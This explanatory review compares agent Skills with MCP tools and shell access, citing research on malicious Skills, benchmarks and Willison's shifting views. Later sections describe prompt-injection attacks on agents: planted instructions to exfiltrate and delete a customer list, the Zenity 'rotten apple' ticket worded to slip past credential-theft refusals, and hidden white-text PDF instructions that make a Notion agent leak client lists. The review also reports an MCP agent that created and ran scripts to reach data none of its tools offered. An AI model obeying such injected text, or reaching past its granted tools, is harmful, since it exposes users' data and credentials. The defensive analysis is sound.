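*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 42,447 Skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, analysed the 31,132 that remained after filtering, and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of those. It defined "vulnerability" broadly, covering deliberate malice, careless programming and risky habits such as failing to specify an exact version of an outside package. About 5.2% of the Skills had patterns severe enough to suggest malicious intent, but the scan couldn't establish that intent.

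The scanner caught 82.5% of the vulnerable Skills in a sample of 200 that the researchers had labelled by hand, and 86.7% of its warnings were correct. Allowing for these errors and for variation between runs, the researchers estimated the true share of vulnerable Skills at 23% to 30%.

Confirmed malicious Skills are much rarer. Several of the same researchers followed up with *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 98,380 Skills from the same two marketplaces. They ran the suspicious Skills in isolated containers, reviewed those that misbehaved, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16% of the total. A single actor was responsible for more than half of them. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of 150,108 Skills from seven registries, in which reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious, or about 0.27%. Of these, 262 were in registries that already had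 security checks. Both percentages are minimums, because neither team manually examined the Skills that its software had passed.

ClawHub, a registry for users of the open-source agent OpenClaw, was much worse. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 Skills there in early 2026. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious, and that 335 of those appeared to come from one campaign. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 Skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examines 703 malicious Skills from ClawHub and also attributes them largely to a few big campaigns. A few attackers could publish hundreds of Skills, so the 12% rate doesn't mean that 12% of Skill authors were malicious.

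Automatic scanners have often given much higher figures, and researchers dispute how many of the warnings are false alarms. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 Skills and found that the share marked as suspicious ranged from 6% on one marketplace to 46.8% on ClawHub. The scanners rarely agreed. Five of them checked the same 27,111 Skills. At least one flagged 8,402 of these, but all five flagged only 33.

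The researchers suspected that scanners were judging Skills without enough context. A Skill that handles passwords looks alarming on its own, but may make sense inside a project for managing passwords. They took 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged and used a model to compare each Skill with the project around it. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

This is good evidence that many warnings are false, but 0.52% is the dangerous share of a sample of flagged cases, not of all Skills. The recheck also left out ClawHub because its Skills had no surrounding GitHub project to examine. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a careful attacker could build a project that looks harmless. Their result is compatible with Koi's count because the two cover different Skills.

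MCP servers carry some of the same risk, because users often install them straight from public code repositories without mandatory review. But when a server runs on the service's own computers, its code stays there, whereas a Skill's scripts run wherever the agent does. Li and colleagues note that a Skill runs in a sandbox when a developer uses it through Claude's API, but that in Claude Code the same Skill has the user's full access to the machine unless the user has turned on isolation.

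## How has the comparison between Skills and MCP held up?

Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, adopted Skills within two months. In mid-December 2025, Willison found that OpenAI had added them to ChatGPT and Codex CLI without announcing it. Codex CLI's instructions to its model described the same loading in stages. On 18 December Anthropic published the format as an open standard, and its home page listed seven adopters, including GitHub and the code editor Cursor. OpenAI's Codex joined the list two days later. In February 2026 OpenAI made Skills available through its API, which lets developers use its models in their own programs. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Willison had guessed the previous December that this might happen, and he found the post by having Claude search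 his blog through an MCP server.

Anthropic had already given MCP to the same foundation in December 2025. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers at that time, and over 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million Skills in community collections, which suggests that Skills did multiply faster, as Willison predicted. But a page of instructions takes far less work to write than a server, and many of those Skills may have no users.

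In his review of 2025, Willison suggested that MCP might be a "one-year wonder". He thought some companies had announced MCP servers mainly because they were under pressure to have an AI strategy. Coding agents had convinced him that Bash, a widely used shell, was the best tool for any situation. Seven months later, in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (Willison, 2026), he still thought Skills had "somewhat eclipsed" MCP, but he was interested in the protocol again.

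A new version of MCP, released on 28 July 2026, helped to change Willison's mind. Under the old design, a harness had to open a session with the server, receive an identification code and send that code with each tool call. The server had to remember every open session, and an operator with several machines had to route each session's requests to the right machine. In the new "stateless" version, each request carries everything the server needs. Joost (2026) pointed out in *MCP goes stateless* that the smallest possible server is now a static website with one function. Willison built three pieces of software for the new version the week it was released, including datasette-mcp, a plugin he had already attempted about three times.

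The revision makes servers easier to build and run, but by itself it does not reduce the space that tool descriptions take up in the context window, which was Willison's original complaint.

### Do Skills help?

The popularity of Skills is weak evidence that they make agents better at their work. *SkillsBench* tests whether they do, using 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to cybersecurity. The researchers ran each task with and without relevant Skills, using 18 combinations of model and harness, and checked the results with automated tests. People had written the Skills for a class of problems rather than for the specific task, and the agent had to find them without a hint. With Skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

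The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6), probably because models already know a lot about programming. That fits Willison's data journalism example, in which an experienced reporter writes down advice the model is unlikely to have. The benefit on ordinary work is probably smaller than the averages, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which Skills made no measurable difference.

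Agents couldn't supply this expertise themselves. With three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own Skills before attempting each task, and the pass rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no Skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the Skills it had written. In other cases, writing them took effort away from the task, or the agent confidently wrote incorrect instructions.

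Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, got the opposite result with a different procedure. Their agent worked through hundreds of business tasks in sequence and could save notes between them. Its success rate rose by 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the software platform, and on one platform the average cost of a task fell by 44%. The notes mostly recorded pitfalls it had run into, such as a setting that did the opposite of what its name suggested. An agent that writes a Skill after solving a problem can draw on that experience instead of having to guess beforehand. Many of the tasks were also variations on one another, so old notes had more chances to be useful.

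### MCP tools and typed commands

*SkillsBench* compares agents with and without Skills, not Skills with MCP. Three other studies compare MCP tools with typed commands, which tests Willison's claim that an agent with a shell can do most of what MCP tools do.

Bechard and colleagues, who work at the software company ServiceNow, tested agents on three business platforms with 729 tasks, such as ordering equipment or updating a record. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent with a terminal completed 72.7% of the tasks, and an agent with ready-made MCP tools completed 32.9% at about the same cost per task. Much of the gap came from missing tools. The MCP server for ServiceNow's own platform offered 83 tools, but none could order an item from the catalogue or do several other things the tasks required, so the MCP agent had no way to complete 210 of that platform's 330 tasks. On the tasks that every kind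 of agent could in principle do, the MCP agent completed 51.6% and the terminal agent still completed 72.7%.

The researchers then gave an agent no terminal and a single tool that could send any request to the platform. It completed 73.5% of the tasks at an average cost of $0.15, compared with $0.56 for the terminal agent. The freedom to make any request helped, and a shell is only one way to provide it. An MCP server could offer the same general tool. Willison's preference for the shell was therefore good practical advice for anyone choosing between a shell and the MCP servers available for download, but the result isn't evidence against the protocol.

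The evidence on token use is much less clear. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave agents one job on GitHub: find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request (a proposal to merge the change) and count the files in a folder. They tested seven harnesses and five models, with either GitHub's MCP server or its gh command. In 13 cases, the same harness and model finished the job both ways. The MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Exact repeats of a run typically differed by a factor of 1.5, so most of these ratios could be due to chance.

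The choice of harness mattered more. In runs with no MCP server attached, Claude Code used 28 times as many tokens as a minimal harness called pi, though Claude Code's figure comes from only two completed runs. When the server was attached, four harnesses sent all 44 of its tool descriptions with every request. A fifth, Hermes, let the model look them up when needed, and its MCP runs used about a third as many tokens. That isn't the only difference between Hermes and the others, but the result agrees with Anthropic's finding that tools needn't fill the context window.

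Agents didn't always use the interface they were given. In an earlier version of the experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues connected the MCP server in 21 runs and left other routes to GitHub open. The agent used only the MCP tools in just six runs, and did the whole job through the shell in another six. Telling the agent which interface to use made little difference. Unless researchers check which interface the agent used, they may attribute the shell's results to MCP.

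In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) tested six models in three simulated environments, offering the same actions either as MCP tools or as typed commands. The better format depended on the task. Qwen3-14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands. Across all 18 pairings of model and environment, commands scored higher in ten and MCP in eight.

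The agent could use only the commands the researchers had registered, so this wasn't a real shell. The study therefore isolates the effect of format, and neither format performed consistently better. The shell's advantage seems to come from how much it lets an agent do, which also makes it dangerous.

### Willison's return to MCP

That danger was Willison's main reason for coming back to MCP. On 31 July 2026 he wrote that giving an agent a shell with internet access is "fraught with risk" and requires a strong model. He now thought MCP tools were easier to audit and control, and simple enough for small models on a laptop to use. He planned to use MCP much more when building sensitive applications.

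His datasette-mcp plugin, for example, gives an agent three tools, which list the databases on a Datasette site, describe a database's tables, and run queries that can read data but not change it. Suppose a company connects an agent to a database of customers and their comments, and an attacker posts a comment telling the agent to copy the customer list to a website and then delete it. With only these three tools, a misled agent can read the list and give its user a false answer, but it can't send the list out or delete it. With a shell, an open network connection and a login that can change the database, it could do both, then search the machine for access keys. A developer can also check the three tools in a few minutes, but can't list everything a shell can do.

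This safety comes from how little the tools can do, but MCP doesn't require tools to be narrow. The general request tool that did so well in the ServiceNow tests would let a misled agent delete any record its login allowed it to. Narrow tools can also fail to contain an agent. On 12 tasks in those tests, the MCP agent created a script on the platform and ran it there to reach data that none of its tools offered. Bechard and colleagues argue that it is better to limit the login's permissions than the list of commands, for example by giving the agent a read-only account.

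Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, are more favourable to MCP in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*. They recommend the command line for a developer's local work and MCP for anything that crosses a security boundary. But they assume that the shell is completely unrestricted and the MCP server is properly configured. In their database example, the command-line agent logs in as an administrator while the MCP tool can only read. Giving both agents a read-only account would remove much of the difference.

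Willison still holds the October argument for coding agents, but no longer treats them as the only case that matters. In a Hacker News comment that September, he wrote that there was "almost no reason" to use MCP with a full terminal agent that has unrestricted internet access. He recommended MCP to people who want to build something less risky, with control over which services the agent can contact, a way to keep keys from it, a sensible way for users to connect new services, and a good log of what the agent did. He had already agreed with the programmer Shrivu Shankar in November 2025 that MCP could still be useful as a secure gateway with a few powerful tools.

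### Can small models use a shell?

There is good evidence that small models can use MCP tools, but less evidence that they need them. In the GitHub experiment, a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) ran on a single workstation. It finished the job with MCP in all five harnesses that supported it, and with typed commands in five out of seven. In the two failures with commands, it stopped after finding the issue in Claude Code and left out the number of files in another harness. The successful run that used the fewest tokens was with commands and took 17,416. With MCP in Codex, the model made 108 tool calls and used 2.4 million tokens, which produced the extreme ratio of 29.

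Shi and colleagues found no overall advantage for named tools in small models either. The three smallest models they tested, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, scored higher with commands in six of nine comparisons.

The ServiceNow tests offer a little more support for Willison's view. Qwen-3.6-27B completed 54.5% of the tasks with a terminal and 31.9% with MCP tools. It scored 23 points below Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro with the terminal, but only 5 points below it with MCP. Gemini completed only 37.1% of the tasks with MCP, largely because the tools for many tasks didn't exist, and this left less room for Qwen to fall behind. The smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that ready-made tools make up for a weaker model.

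In December 2025 Willison hadn't yet found a model that could run on his own machine and use Bash reliably enough for a coding agent. Newer small models can evidently manage short, familiar jobs, but a coding agent may need hundreds of commands in a session, which none of these experiments tested. Simple tools also need some care. In *datasette-mcp 0.2*, Willison (2026) labelled each value in a query's results with its column name, because weaker models might otherwise lose track of which value belonged to which column.

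### Mixing tools and protecting keys

Two tools that are safe alone can be dangerous together, so checking them one at a time isn't enough. In 2025, a few months after MCP's release, Willison warned that letting users combine tools made those users responsible for preventing data theft. The datasette-mcp tools can give an agent private data and, if strangers can write to the database, untrusted text. Adding a tool that sends messages would complete the lethal trifecta.

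Willison described a real example that August. The security company Zenity Labs planted instructions in a support request, which another system copied into Jira, a program for tracking work. A developer who asked Cursor to read the ticket through Jira's MCP server could set off the attack. In the ticket, Zenity asked the agent to look for a "rotten apple" in the project's files and check it on a website. The "apple" was an access token, but Zenity avoided that term because models often refuse to steal credentials.

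A tool may also do more than its name suggests. The following month, Abi Raghuram showed that an agent in the note-taking application Notion could leak a list of clients through its search tool, because the tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms. An attacker only had to get someone to ask the agent to summarize a PDF that contained instructions in white text on a white background.

Named tools at least make these combinations easier to look for. Tim Kellogg proposed marking a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted text, and blue if it can do something an attacker must not be able to trigger. The harness could then stop an agent from using both colours together. Kellogg labelled about 200 tools this way. A shell with internet access would be both red and blue.

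Keeping keys away from the agent is a separate advantage that doesn't depend on narrow tools. In the comment that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Sean Lynch suggested that the ideal form of MCP might be "just an auth gateway for the API and nothing else". The gateway would log in to a service on the agent's behalf and pass on whatever requests the agent made. The agent would have the broad access that worked so well in the ServiceNow tests, but it couldn't read the key. A misled agent could still misuse the account through the gateway, so the account would need tight limits.
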